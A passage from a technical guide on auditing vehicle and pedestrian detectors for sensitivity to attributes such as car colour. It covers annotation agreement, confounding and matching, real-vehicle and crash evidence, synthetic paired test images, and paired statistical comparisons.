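To check the labels, five annotators independently labelled the same 3,000 or so vehicles. All five agreed on the colour of only 47% of them. Much of the disagreement was about whether to answer at all: among vehicles to which everyone gave a definite colour, the five agreed on 75%. Fernández Llorca and colleagues summarise agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

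where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For colour, P was 0.70 and Pₑ 0.19, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Vehicle type did better (0.78) and the size or style of a car worse (0.56).

The missing labels may do more harm than the disagreements. Annotators marked colour as unknown at night unless the lighting was good enough, so a comparison by colour mostly covers cars in daylight or under street lamps. Some colours may also lose more labels than others. On a dim street, a white car may still look white when a dark blue one has no visible colour. The comparison would then leave out hard cases from the blue group but not the white one, making blue cars look easier to detect than they are.

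Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, pooled 84,835 vehicle images from seven Brazilian data sets and found that nobody could reliably tell the vehicle's colour in 33,474 of them (39%). The main reasons were infrared night cameras, glare and poor light. The share ranged from 13% to 58% across the data sets, so colour labels are more complete for some cameras than for others.

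They also trained classifiers to decide whether an image shows colour reliably, which would let an auditor set doubtful cases aside automatically. EfficientNetV2, a standard network, was right 93.5% of the time when its training images came from all seven data sets. But such a classifier can evidently overfit, as a detector can. Its accuracy fell to 83.1% on data sets it had not seen. When it was trained only on images from fixed traffic cameras and tested on images from other kinds of camera, its accuracy was 67.2%, while always answering "not reliable" would have scored 51%.

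Colour classifiers make more mistakes than their headline scores suggest. In *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images* (2025), Al-Saddik, Philip and Haidar trained several on photographs from police cars in New South Wales, Australia, and tested them on 29,937 images of 1,809 number plates. The classifiers chose from nine colours and were right on 77% to 79% of single images. A majority vote over all the images of one plate raised the best result to 85.2%. The best result was higher for make (93.7%) than for body shape (82.9%), probably because a badge or grille identifies a make, while a hatchback and a compact SUV have similar outlines.

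Sorting colours only into bright and dark was much easier, with about 92% right on single images and up to 94.9% with voting. But this split groups rare bright colours with common ones, so it can't reveal a failure on lime green. A general-purpose model still needed training. YOLO-World, a detector that accepts class names as text, identified the colour correctly in at most 15.4% of cases before the researchers trained it on the police images.

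As with detectors, a high overall score can hide poor accuracy on rare colours. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (Orrú, Foggiatto and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% accuracy over all images from Brazilian surveillance cameras, but only 79.7% when the accuracies of the 13 colour classes are averaged. The data set has 7,381 images of white vehicles and 34 of brown ones. Each test set contained a fifth of the images, including about seven of brown vehicles, so a single mistake changed the accuracy for brown by about 14 points.

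Random labelling errors usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 1.4% of cars are green, and that a classifier recognises 80% of them but also labels 1% of all other cars green. Only 53% of the cars it labels green are actually green. If the detector misses 20% of green cars and 4% of others, the measured miss rate for "green" cars will be 12.5%, and the gap of 16 points will shrink to about half. This is quick to fix for a rare colour, because a person can check every car that the classifier labelled green. Finding the green cars that it labelled as something else takes longer.

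Colour-labelling errors that depend on the lighting are more serious, because they can create a false gap between colours. Orrú and colleagues found that their classifier often called grey cars black in shadow or low contrast. If shaded cars are also harder to detect, black cars will seem harder to detect than grey ones even if paint makes no difference.

Most of their reference colours came from official vehicle documents, which avoids this problem. The exception is the class "unknown", which the data set's creators assigned to about a quarter of the images, mainly infrared night shots and motorcycles, because they could not reliably determine the colour. A documented colour describes the car's paint, which may not be clear in the image. Two reviewers checked 785 of the classifier's errors and judged that in 58.5% of them the image did not contain enough evidence to assign the documented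 colour, though they agreed with each other only moderately. Visible colour suits an audit of whether colour affects the detector, while documented colour suits an audit of whether owners of black cars face a higher risk.

### Comparing like with like

A comparison between car colours can be unfair even if every label is correct. Suppose a detector misses 4% of cars by day and 20% at night, whatever their colour. If the test set shows a larger share of its dark cars than of its other cars at night, the detector will miss dark cars more often overall, even though colour has no effect.

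| | Dark cars | Light cars |
|---|---|---|
| By day | 600 cars, 24 missed | 900 cars, 36 missed |
| At night | 400 cars, 80 missed | 100 cars, 20 missed |
| Total | 10.4% missed | 5.6% missed |

The detector seems to miss dark cars almost twice as often as light ones, although colour has no effect. Time of day is a confounder because it affects the miss rate and differs between the two groups. One remedy is to stratify, comparing dark and light cars separately for day and night. To get a single figure, the auditor then averages the day and night gaps in miss rate, using the same weights for both colours. In this example both gaps are zero, so the average is also zero.

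Matching is the other common remedy. For each dark car, the auditor picks a light car from the same camera and time of day, with a similar box size, viewing angle and degree of occlusion, and then compares the two sets. This controls for several conditions at once, but it discards every car without a match, which often includes rare cars. A regression model can adjust for many conditions while discarding less data, but it requires more assumptions. None of these methods can correct for a condition that nobody recorded.

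Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested how well eight detectors find pedestrians in four collections of street images. Four of the detectors find many kinds of object and four find only pedestrians. The researchers labelled 16,070 pedestrians by gender and 20,115 by age, and had 3,513 labels for skin tone, all from BDD100K. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did significantly worse on children.

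Li and colleagues also report the results by time of day, which reveals something odd about the total.

| Average miss rate | Adults | Children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 18.8% | 41.3% | 22.5 |
| At night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 25.5 |
| All images | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

The overall gap is smaller than both the daytime gap and the night gap because the adults' total includes more of the hard night cases. The miss rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night images. If both groups had the same share of night images, the gap would be about 23 points, so confounding by time of day reduced the overall gap.

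Analysing day and night images separately changed the conclusion about gender. Over all images, the detectors missed women 1.2 percentage points more often than men, which was not a significant difference. The gap was 0.1 points by day and 3.4 points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often.

The result for skin tone is closer to a true null. On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a gap of 0.4 points. But that average combines differences in opposite directions. Three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of those gaps was significant. With only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, the largest of those gaps has a standard error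 of about 2 points, so that detector's true gap could be several points. The detectors therefore show no shared bias by skin tone in this data set, but that doesn't mean each one treats both groups alike.

By contrast, the detectors clearly missed children more often than adults, but it's uncertain why. Li and colleagues point out that children have smaller boxes and that the pedestrians the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes, but they did not compare children with adults of the same box size. The gap remained when they randomly removed up to 80% of the adults. But random removal leaves the mix of adult box sizes roughly unchanged, so this result shows only that the gap doesn't depend on the ratio of adults to children in the test set, and it can't separate the effect of age from that of size.

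An auditor can match children and adults by distance from the camera or by box height, depending on the question. Matching by distance would show whether a child is more likely to be missed than an adult in the same place, which is what matters for safety. Matching by box height would show whether anything about a child besides its size in the image causes misses. The same choice arises with small cars, which fill fewer pixels than SUVs at the same distance. If a detector misses a small model more often but the gap disappears after matching by box size, it may have trouble with small objects in general rather than with that model, though small cars on the road would still be at greater risk.

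### Tests with real vehicles

A tester can change one thing about a real car instead of adjusting for conditions afterwards. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) mounted flashing emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed the cars with the lights off and then on, using cameras from seven driver-assistance systems, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They then ran four widely used detectors, all trained on COCO, on the frames.

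With the lights off, the detectors all detected a white Honda Civic with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 0.4. SSD's confidence was 0.98 in one frame before the lights came on and 0.03 in another afterwards. Some lights were more disruptive than others. Under blue lights, Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but under red and blue lights it scored the car below 0.4 in about 20% of frames.

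Two further results strongly suggest that the lights were the cause. The confidence scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured when pointed at the blue lights. The researchers also filmed a grey Ford Fiesta ten times as daylight faded, with the lights on and off. Confidence stayed high in good daylight even with the lights flashing, and in darkness with them off. It became unstable only when the lights flashed in darkness.

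Feldman and colleagues also compared four cars in the dark: a white and a silver Toyota RAV4, a yellow Fiat Panda and a red Peugeot 207. Faster R-CNN's confidence fluctuated 1.3 times a second for all of them, so the disturbance isn't limited to one colour. The researchers don't report how far the confidence fell for each car, so colour might still affect the strength of the disturbance. Only the two Toyotas come close to isolating colour, because the other cars were different models, and white and silver are both common. A more informative test would film one model in a common and a rare colour, with the lights on and off, and compare the lowest confidence scores.

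It is also unclear how much these results reflect the training data, since a bright flash can hide a car from any camera. The researchers used Tesla's camera but not its detector, so their results don't show what a Tesla would do.

In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, published night-time tests of automatic emergency braking in three small SUVs. Each drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The testers dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black clothes with reflective strips, and varied the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. Reflective clothing made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to respond.

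For a driver or a pedestrian, this test is stronger evidence than any score on a photograph because it covers the whole system from the lens to the brakes. But that also means an engineer can't tell from the result which part failed. The detector may have missed the dummy, or another part of the system may have discarded a correct detection. Results for three models from one period also may not hold for other cars or later software. Still, the test keeps the dummy, speed and route constant while the clothes change, and the same design would work for a target car with different paint or wraps.

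### What crash and recall reports can show

Crashes are the least controlled evidence and are easy to overinterpret. Feldman and colleagues began with 16 crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on hit parked emergency vehicles. Their experiments suggest one way flashing lights could have contributed. But they did not have Tesla's detector or its footage of the crashes, and they note that investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause.

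Two recalls of driverless cars at first look like cases of overfitting to ordinary vehicles, because they followed crashes with vehicles that are surely rare in most training sets. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles.

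The recall reports that Cruise and Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator instead describe errors in predicting where a vehicle would go, which is a later step than detecting it. Cruise reported that its software could inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles. Waymo reported that its software incorrectly predicted the motion of the towed pickup because the pickup's orientation persistently differed from the tow truck's. Neither company blamed missing training data or said that its car failed to see the other vehicle. Scarce training examples may have contributed to the prediction errors, but that is a guess.

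Recall reports, like the error table of Dreossi and colleagues, lack a base rate, so one crash with an articulated bus isn't enough to tell whether such buses are riskier than ordinary ones. In an audit, these reports are mainly useful for suggesting attributes that nobody had thought to label, such as whether a vehicle bends in the middle or faces away from its direction of travel.

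## Making test images that differ in one attribute

Paired test images show one scene twice with a single attribute changed, such as the same hatchback at the same junction in silver and then in lime green. If the detector finds the silver car but misses the green one, the colour change caused the difference, as long as nothing else changed. An audit of street photographs is less conclusive because it can't correct for conditions that nobody recorded.

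Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that last condition. The table compares four ways of making such images.

| Method | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering 3D models | Exact, for any property the software can vary | Depends on the models, and shiny surfaces are hard | Someone must buy or build each model, but an image then takes about a second |
| Placing vehicles in reconstructed drives | Exact for position and motion, but hard to separate paint from lighting | Real streets, with faults in reflections and on sides the camera never saw | Recorded drives, scanned vehicles and computing time for each street |
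| Chaining several image generators | Separate steps for type, colour, angle, size and background, but each step may alter other details | Close to a photograph, with some impossible scenes | No 3D models, and up to about 50 seconds per image |
| Editing a photograph by written instruction | Only what an instruction can express, with some accidental changes | Starts from a real photograph | Little to produce, but people must check the edits |

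### Rendered objects

Software can change one setting in a 3D scene and render it again. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a testing tool that works this way. The user supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings and lists what may vary, such as the viewing angle, the zoom or the object's surface. The tool renders the combinations, runs the vision model on them and records both successes and failures.

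The researchers tested an image classifier on household objects, not a detector on cars, but their experiments show how exact control over images can help test a suspected cause of errors. The classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. The researchers suspected that it relied on seeing coffee, since the mugs in its training photographs usually contained some. To test this, they kept the view fixed and filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of viewpoints. One author went from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

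In another experiment, the classifier usually recognised an orange at twofold zoom but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing zoom against only one background could have missed this failure.

Exact control also makes it easy to test appearances that never occur in reality. When Leclerc and colleagues covered objects in animal skin, accuracy fell by 90 to 95% on images that the classifier had got right. A crocodile-skin teapot looks so unlike any real teapot that this result is weak evidence of how the classifier handles ordinary variation. For cars, changing silver to a colour that manufacturers sell is more informative than changing it to zebra stripes.

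The tester also needs to measure the classifier's accuracy before changing anything in the image. On a plain white background and in an easy pose, the classifier recognised the rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for real photographs of bowls. The 3D model of the bowl was evidently unusual in some way, so a failure on the same bowl in another scene would be hard to interpret.

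Making these images rarely takes too much computing time. *PUG* (2023) presents 215,040 images made with the game engine Unreal Engine, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles. Each image took about a second to render, so 64 graphics processors finished the set in about an hour. Because the set is complete, it includes every version of each image that differs in only one attribute. In the same hour, the processors could render roughly 50 car models in 20 colours, from 12 angles and against 18 backgrounds. But someone would first have to find good 3D models of the 50 cars, with paint that can be changed separately from the lights, glass and trim.

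Leclerc and colleagues also tested whether results on rendered images hold for real ones. For each of several objects, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated these scenes in a studio, using a phone app to line up the object, and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. Unrelated results would have matched 50% of the time, because half of the renderings were chosen as failures, so the renderings were informative about real images.

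The match was worse for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill. Ordinary 3D scanning can't measure how shiny a surface is, and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. This is a particular problem for cars, whose surfaces are mostly glossy paint and glass, so a rendered change from solid to metallic paint needs more checking than a change of viewing angle.

### Real streets with replaceable vehicles

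Testers can use software to reconstruct a street from a recorded drive instead of building one by hand. Many current systems use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the renderings match the recorded images. If the software keeps each vehicle's blobs separate from the street's, a tester can move or replace the vehicle. However, the camera recorded each vehicle from only a few angles, and the sides it didn't record tend to render poorly.

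In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) generate a complete 3D vehicle from a single image. They adapted an existing image-to-3D generator using 600,000 pictures of about 20,000 real vehicles. The system fits the new vehicle to the size and position recorded in the original drive and adds a shadow where it meets the road.

They then compared the old and new renderings by having a planner, the software that chooses a path, drive through 54 simulated encounters with each. The other vehicle followed the same instructions each time, and only its rendering differed. The planner avoided a collision in 12 encounters with the ordinary reconstruction (22.2%) and in 34 with the complete vehicle (63.0%). There were no matching real drives, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, but the comparison shows that rendering quality alone can change the collision-avoidance rate by 41 percentage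 points. If a yellow test car is a worse reconstruction than the silver one, the detector may well do worse on it even if the colour has no effect.

Lighting causes a similar problem, because a car scanned in bright sunshine keeps its highlights when software moves it to a dark street. In *DecoupleGS*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) estimate the local light from the surrounding street and adjust the car's colours to fit. When they left this step out, an angular measure of lighting error rose from 6.8 to 48.5 degrees. With the step included, the system still drew about 35 frames a second in moderate traffic on one graphics card.

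They also ran a planner on real images and on renderings of the same scenes. The average error of its predicted path was 0.76 metres on the real images and 0.82 metres on the renderings, compared with 0.94 to 1.15 metres for three other simulators. The small gap is encouraging, but the planner could still go wrong in different scenes on the renderings than on the real images.

Neither of these studies changed a vehicle's colour alone. Replacing one scanned car with another changes the model, colour and finish together. Recolouring a scanned car would change only the colour, provided the software can separate the paint's colour from reflected light. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their quick relighting method may handle reflections poorly.

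### Editing a photograph

Image editors that follow written instructions need neither a 3D model nor a reconstructed street. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving software, used the editor FLUX.2 to make 400 pairs of images for each of four changes: removing the vehicle ahead, adding a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding heavy rain. Each instruction specified the change and required the rest of the scene or its layout to stay the same.

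The researchers chose suitable photographs by rule. To remove a vehicle, they needed one in the camera car's own lane, between 5 and 30 metres ahead. To add a pedestrian, they needed an open road with nothing in the way for 40 metres. Two annotators then inspected every edited image against three criteria:

- The intended change is complete.
- The road, the other road users and the camera's viewpoint are the same as before.
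- The image looks like a photograph, with no visible faults.

They rejected and replaced 1.82% of the first attempts, or about 30 of 1,600. The study didn't test detectors or change any car's colour, but its protocol would suit a colour test with few changes. The annotators would also need to check that the lights, windows and number plate stayed the same and that the new colour looked plausible in the scene's light.

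The results also show why a tester shouldn't compare unlike edits. Yang and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the internal features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Night and rain moved them by 0.69 on average, while changes to vehicles and pedestrians moved them by 0.30. But night and rain alter nearly every pixel, and removing a car alters only one region. Similarly, if a detector responds more to rain than to green paint, that alone doesn't mean it has a worse problem with rain.

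*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of edits as well. A detector first lists the objects in a photograph. A vision-language model takes the list and the image and proposes at most one edit. A program checks the proposal against a fixed list of permitted changes, such as turning a green traffic light red, and an image editor carries out the valid ones. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. For the other 385, the model either found nothing suitable or made an invalid proposal.

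In one of the failures they publish, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted several parked cars. This would unfairly lower a detector's score, because the tester would normally reuse the boxes that people drew on the original photograph and so count each deleted car as a miss. One safeguard is to copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited car. This loses any tint that the new paint would have cast on the road, but it guarantees that the rest of the scene is identical.

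Written criteria help the people or models that check the edits. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026) includes detailed criteria for edited photographs of cars. For an edit that should turn the wheel rims red, the judge must look only at the colour of the rims and accept any visible shade of red, however dull. The judge must not answer yes just because the edit was meant to make them red. These criteria establish whether the change happened. A paired test needs a stricter standard, because a washed-out red isn't a fair test of a bright red. It also needs a separate question about whether anything else changed.

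### Building a car in five steps

A written instruction is a poor way to turn a car by exactly 50 degrees. Boreiko and colleagues demonstrate this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They asked for a blue sports car, rotated by 50 degrees, on a grey background. The angles were inconsistent and usually wrong, some cars ran off the edge of the image, and in one picture the model confused the colour of the car with that of the background. Their SCROD pipeline therefore handles each property in a separate step:

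1. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, cuts a car out of a photograph taken from the side (4 seconds).
2. An edge detector traces the lines of the car. ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that makes it follow a given drawing, then produces a new car from those lines and a short description such as "new green sports car" (20 seconds).
3. After another cut-out, a model called Zero-1-to-3 draws the car from the requested angle (2 seconds), and a further model sharpens the result (19 seconds).
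4. Simple image operations shrink the car and move it into position.
5. The background becomes either a plain colour or a scene that another generator paints around the car (5 seconds).

Together, the steps take about 50 seconds on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. A tester who changes only the background can reuse the car and repeat just the last step.

For the last step, Boreiko and colleagues retrained an image-filling model on 19,721 pictures from COCO and BDD100K, teaching it to restore the original surroundings of cut-out objects. Ordinary models often continued the car beyond its outline and turned it into something larger, which would make the true bounding box wrong.

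SCROD gives much finer control than a text prompt, but Step 2 draws a new car along the same lines instead of repainting the original, so the lights, the windows or the shine of the bodywork can change along with the colour. Step 3 then has to invent the sides of the car that the photograph didn't show. Both steps rely on generators with their own training data, and the researchers expect the method to extend to other objects that are well represented in that data. The method may therefore draw rare cars worst, although those are the cars on which a tester most wants to check the detector.

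### What SCROD found

On plain backgrounds in 11 colours, with 16 random versions of each car, the average error rate was 7% for YOLOv5x6, 17% for RetinaNet, 27% for Faster R-CNN, 30% for FCOS and 59% for YOLOv5n, the smallest of the five detectors. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that detectors can deal well with the synthetic images. YOLOv5x6's result supports this, since it recognised a car in 93% of the images, so most of them contain a recognisable car. YOLOv5n failed so often that its errors are weak evidence about any particular colour or car, though its error rate doesn't show that the images are bad.

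The researchers list several combinations with especially high error rates. Three of them show different patterns:

| Car and background | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan from the side, shrunk sixfold, on blue | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car from the side, on grey | 94% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Black sports car turned by 90 degrees, on blue | 98% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 83% |

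Only YOLOv5n had serious trouble with the sedan, which it usually labelled an aeroplane. The other detectors nearly always got the same images right, so the fault is probably in YOLOv5n. The cause is less clear for the yellow sports car, because RetinaNet always labelled it a motorcycle, Faster R-CNN never did, and the other three detectors sometimes did. All five failed on the black sports car, and their most frequent wrong labels included kite and giraffe. Perhaps the picture no longer looked much like a car, or perhaps none of the detectors had learned to recognise a car from that angle without a road under it.

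SCROD tested the effect of car colour in realistic scenes, including 16 generated images of a pink coupe in a city in thundery weather. FCOS classified the coupe as a bus in all 16 images and RetinaNet did so in 15, while Faster R-CNN made no errors. RetinaNet recognised a car when the coupe was black. It also classified an orange smart car on a lawn as a truck or a bus in all 16 images, but recognised the black version.

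These examples are weak evidence that the detectors have a problem with pink coupes. All 16 images contain the same generated car on different backgrounds, so they show that the error persists when the surroundings change, but not that it occurs with other pink coupes. The backgrounds of the pink and black cars also differ, because the generator created each one from a description that included the car's colour. As in *Scenic*, the researchers started from failures, which almost any change might have removed. A stronger test would generate many pink and black coupes, place both colours on the same backgrounds and report the results for every pair.

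### Two cars on a road

SCROD can place only one car in the middle of the image. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) extended it to several cars on a road. The paper's method, BEV2EGO, converts a map seen from above (the bird's-eye view, or BEV) into the view from a vehicle's own camera (EGO).

Camera geometry determines where each car appears, and its height in the image shrinks in proportion to its distance. The viewing angle needs a correction because the camera sees a different side of a car that is to the left or right. For example, a car turned by 45 degrees appears at 45 degrees when it is straight ahead, but at 90 degrees when it is far enough to the right. SCROD supplies each car at the corrected angle, and a generator fills in the surroundings. The generator also receives an outline of the road, because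 SCROD's own version sometimes put cars on trees or on the sea.

The researchers generated 1,200 scenes with two cars close together. They chose at random from five types of car, 11 colours and six kinds of background, and varied the positions, angles and resolution. They made nine images of each scene with different random seeds, or 10,800 in all.

For each image, they took the highest confidence that the detector gave to any "car" box with enough overlap with the true box. At a single IoU threshold, the score for a scene, in percent, is

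score = 100 × (1 − median of the nine confidences),

and lower is better. They call the average over several IoU thresholds the Mean Median Score. The median makes the score insensitive to a few bad images. If a detector gives a car 0.95 in five images and misses it completely in the other four, the score is 5, the same as if it had never missed. This suits a search for errors that persist across random variation, but it understates how often a detector fails.

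The table gives the scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for five of the ten models, next to their average precision on COCO, where higher is better.

| Detector | Average precision on COCO | All scenes | Coupe | Sedan | SUV | Smart car | Sports car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 14.6 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
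| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 | 36.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 42.9 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 52.1 | 57.0 |

YOLOv5x6 has the best average precision of the five detectors but does much worse than Faster R-CNN on the generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely on average scores alone. That advice is sound, but the reversal may come from how the two scores are calculated. Average precision depends only on the order of a detector's confidence scores, while the new score depends on their size. A detector that finds every car would score 35 if its confidence were always 0.65, and 5 if it were always 0.95.

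The scores of the other five models add to this suspicion. All five YOLO models in the study scored 31.5 or more, while the five models of other kinds scored 17.9 or less. The YOLO models may be worse at finding these cars, or they may just give lower confidences. To tell which, we would need each detector's miss rate at the threshold its users would choose, which the study doesn't report.

### Scores by type and colour

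Confidence scales are less of a problem when comparing types of car within one detector. Sports cars had the worst score for eight of the ten detectors. Smart cars had the worst or second-worst score for nine, which might suggest the detectors have trouble with very small or unusual cars.

The researchers repeated the test with larger cars, three to a scene, with two following each other and the third coming the other way. Smart cars now had the best or second-best score for nine of the ten detectors, and sports cars had the worst for only five. The detectors ranked in a fairly similar order to before, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the same order). But the change of layout turned smart cars from one of the hardest types into one of the easiest, so a ranking of car types from one layout shouldn't be treated as a general property of the detectors.

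No single colour was worst. Averaged over the ten models in the two-car scenes, the worst scores were for brown coupes, white sedans, black sports cars and orange SUVs. White and black are among the most common colours on the road, so the rarity of a colour doesn't by itself explain the poor scores. Pink coupes scored 19.6 and black ones 24.2, the opposite of what the SCROD example would suggest. The comparison isn't exact, because BEV2EGO's tests didn't include FCOS or RetinaNet, but it shows that one striking pair is weak evidence about a colour in general.

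Many of the differences between colours may also be noise. The 2,400 cars cover 55 combinations of type and colour, or about 44 cars each, and the cars in different combinations stood in different scenes. If the average score varies by 30 points from scene to scene, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points between the best and worst of 11 colours. The gap was 20 points for sedans and between 8 and 14 for the other types, so on this assumption only the gap for sedans is larger than expected from chance. Repainting the same cars in the same scenes would have been a much more sensitive test, and BEV2EGO could generate such pairs.

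The newest detectors in the study, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, date from 2023. Gagvani and colleagues use the more recent YOLO26, but only to list objects for their image editor. The scores above therefore don't show how a current detector would perform. The researchers have published BEV2EGO's code, so an engineer can generate similar scenes and run a newer model on them.

### Checking the images

Boreiko and colleagues used automatic measures to choose their background generator, because inspecting 10,800 images by hand would take a long time. They compared each car's outline before and after adding the background, and measured how much the pixels inside it changed. They also used a visual question-answering model to check whether each image showed an asphalt road and what colour the car was. Such a model can catch a sedan that came out the wrong colour. But it may fail to recognise an unusual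 car for the same reason that a detector does, so a tester who relied on it could throw away good images of rare cars.

Agreement between detectors, which Boreiko and colleagues used to defend the SCROD images, has a similar weakness, because detectors that learned from the same photographs can share the same gaps. If COCO contains hardly any three-wheeled vans, all the detectors trained on it may miss a good picture of one. A person should therefore check whether the car looks real before an image is discarded because every detector failed on it.

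Another check is to run the same process without changing the attribute, for example by asking an editor to paint a silver car silver. Any difference in the detector's output then comes from the editing. If the detector stops detecting 5% of the cars after a silver-to-silver edit and 6% after a silver-to-green one, the change to green accounts for only about 1 percentage point of the loss.

None of these checks can replace a comparison with real images. Boreiko and colleagues attempted one for occlusion, where one car partly hides another. They cut cars out of real photographs and slid one in front of the other in small steps, making 600 images against six backgrounds. These images were therefore composites, not single photographs. They then compared the detectors' scores on these composites with their scores on generated cars seen from the side. The average rank correlation was 0.91 for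 the detectors in their main analysis, but only 0.66 when they included all the detectors.

This is reasonable evidence that the generated scenes are useful for studying occlusion. It doesn't validate the colour results, because the researchers didn't vary the colour of the real cars. They chose occlusion because they only had to move one car to test it, and they know of no set of real photographs that matches their generated scenes in type, colour, position and angle. A well-equipped tester could run a small version of the test for colour by photographing one car before and after applying a coloured wrap, generating the same two images, and checking whether the detector's confidence changes by a similar amount in both pairs.

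## Estimating sensitivity from test results

Paired test images produce two detector outputs for each scene, whether the images came from a renderer, a reconstructed street or an image editor. To estimate sensitivity from these outputs, the tester has to choose an outcome to compare, calculate its average change across scenes, and estimate how much that average might vary with a different set of scenes.

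### Choosing the outcome

| Outcome | Value for each image | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 1 if no "car" box matches the car, otherwise 0 | Depends on the score and IoU thresholds |
| Extra box | Number of boxes that match no object | One image can contain several |
| Wrong class | 1 if the best-placed box has another class, otherwise 0 | Usually counts as a missed car too |
| Confidence | Highest score of a matching "car" box, or 0 if there is none | Can change without affecting any decision |
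| Box position | IoU of the matching box | Exists only if the detector finds the car |

The choice of measure can determine whether a test finds sensitivity. In *Scenic*, the miss rate alone would have shown almost no sensitivity to the car model, although the number of extra boxes changed a great deal. Confidence can show changes too small to affect the miss rate. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.70 in every scene, the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. Whether that fall matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the score.

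Comparing box positions can be misleading if the detector misses the hardest pink cars, because those cars have no IoU and the remaining pink boxes may look better placed than the white ones. One solution is to raise the IoU threshold to, say, 0.75 and count any box below it as a miss, which keeps every scene in the comparison.

The tester should choose one main outcome before seeing the results, because trying five outcomes gives chance five opportunities to produce a difference.

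### The paired difference

In a hypothetical example, a tester renders 400 scenes twice, once with a white car and once with a pink one, and counts how often the detector finds the car.

| | Pink car found | Pink car missed |
|---|---|---|
| White car found | 360 | 28 |
| White car missed | 6 | 6 |

The detector finds 388 white cars (97.0%) and 366 pink ones (91.5%). If b is the number of scenes in which it finds only the white car, c the number in which it finds only the pink car, and n the number of scenes, the paired difference in detection rate and its standard error are

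D = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here D is 22/400, or 5.5 percentage points, and the standard error (SE) is 1.43 points. The 95% confidence interval is D ± 1.96 × SE, or about 2.7 to 8.3 points.

If the white and pink cars had appeared in two separate sets of 400 scenes, the standard error would be

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. This gives 1.63 points and an interval of about 2.3 to 8.7. Pairing narrows the interval because some scenes are hard in both colours, and those scenes no longer add noise to the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty. It is modest here, because few scenes defeat the detector in both colours. Even so, matching the paired precision would take about 520 scenes for each colour, or 1,040 different scenes in place of 400.

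The simple formula for the interval fails when the two colours rarely disagree. If a tester ran 50 scenes and found no disagreements, the formula would give an interval from 0 to 0, as if 50 scenes had proved that colour has no effect. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) discusses several alternatives, including an adjustment by Bonett and Price that adds one to b, one to c and two to n before calculating the interval. For the 50 scenes, this gives a much more sensible interval of −5.3 to 5.3 points. For the 400 scenes, it gives 2.6 to 8.3, almost the same as before.

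### McNemar's test

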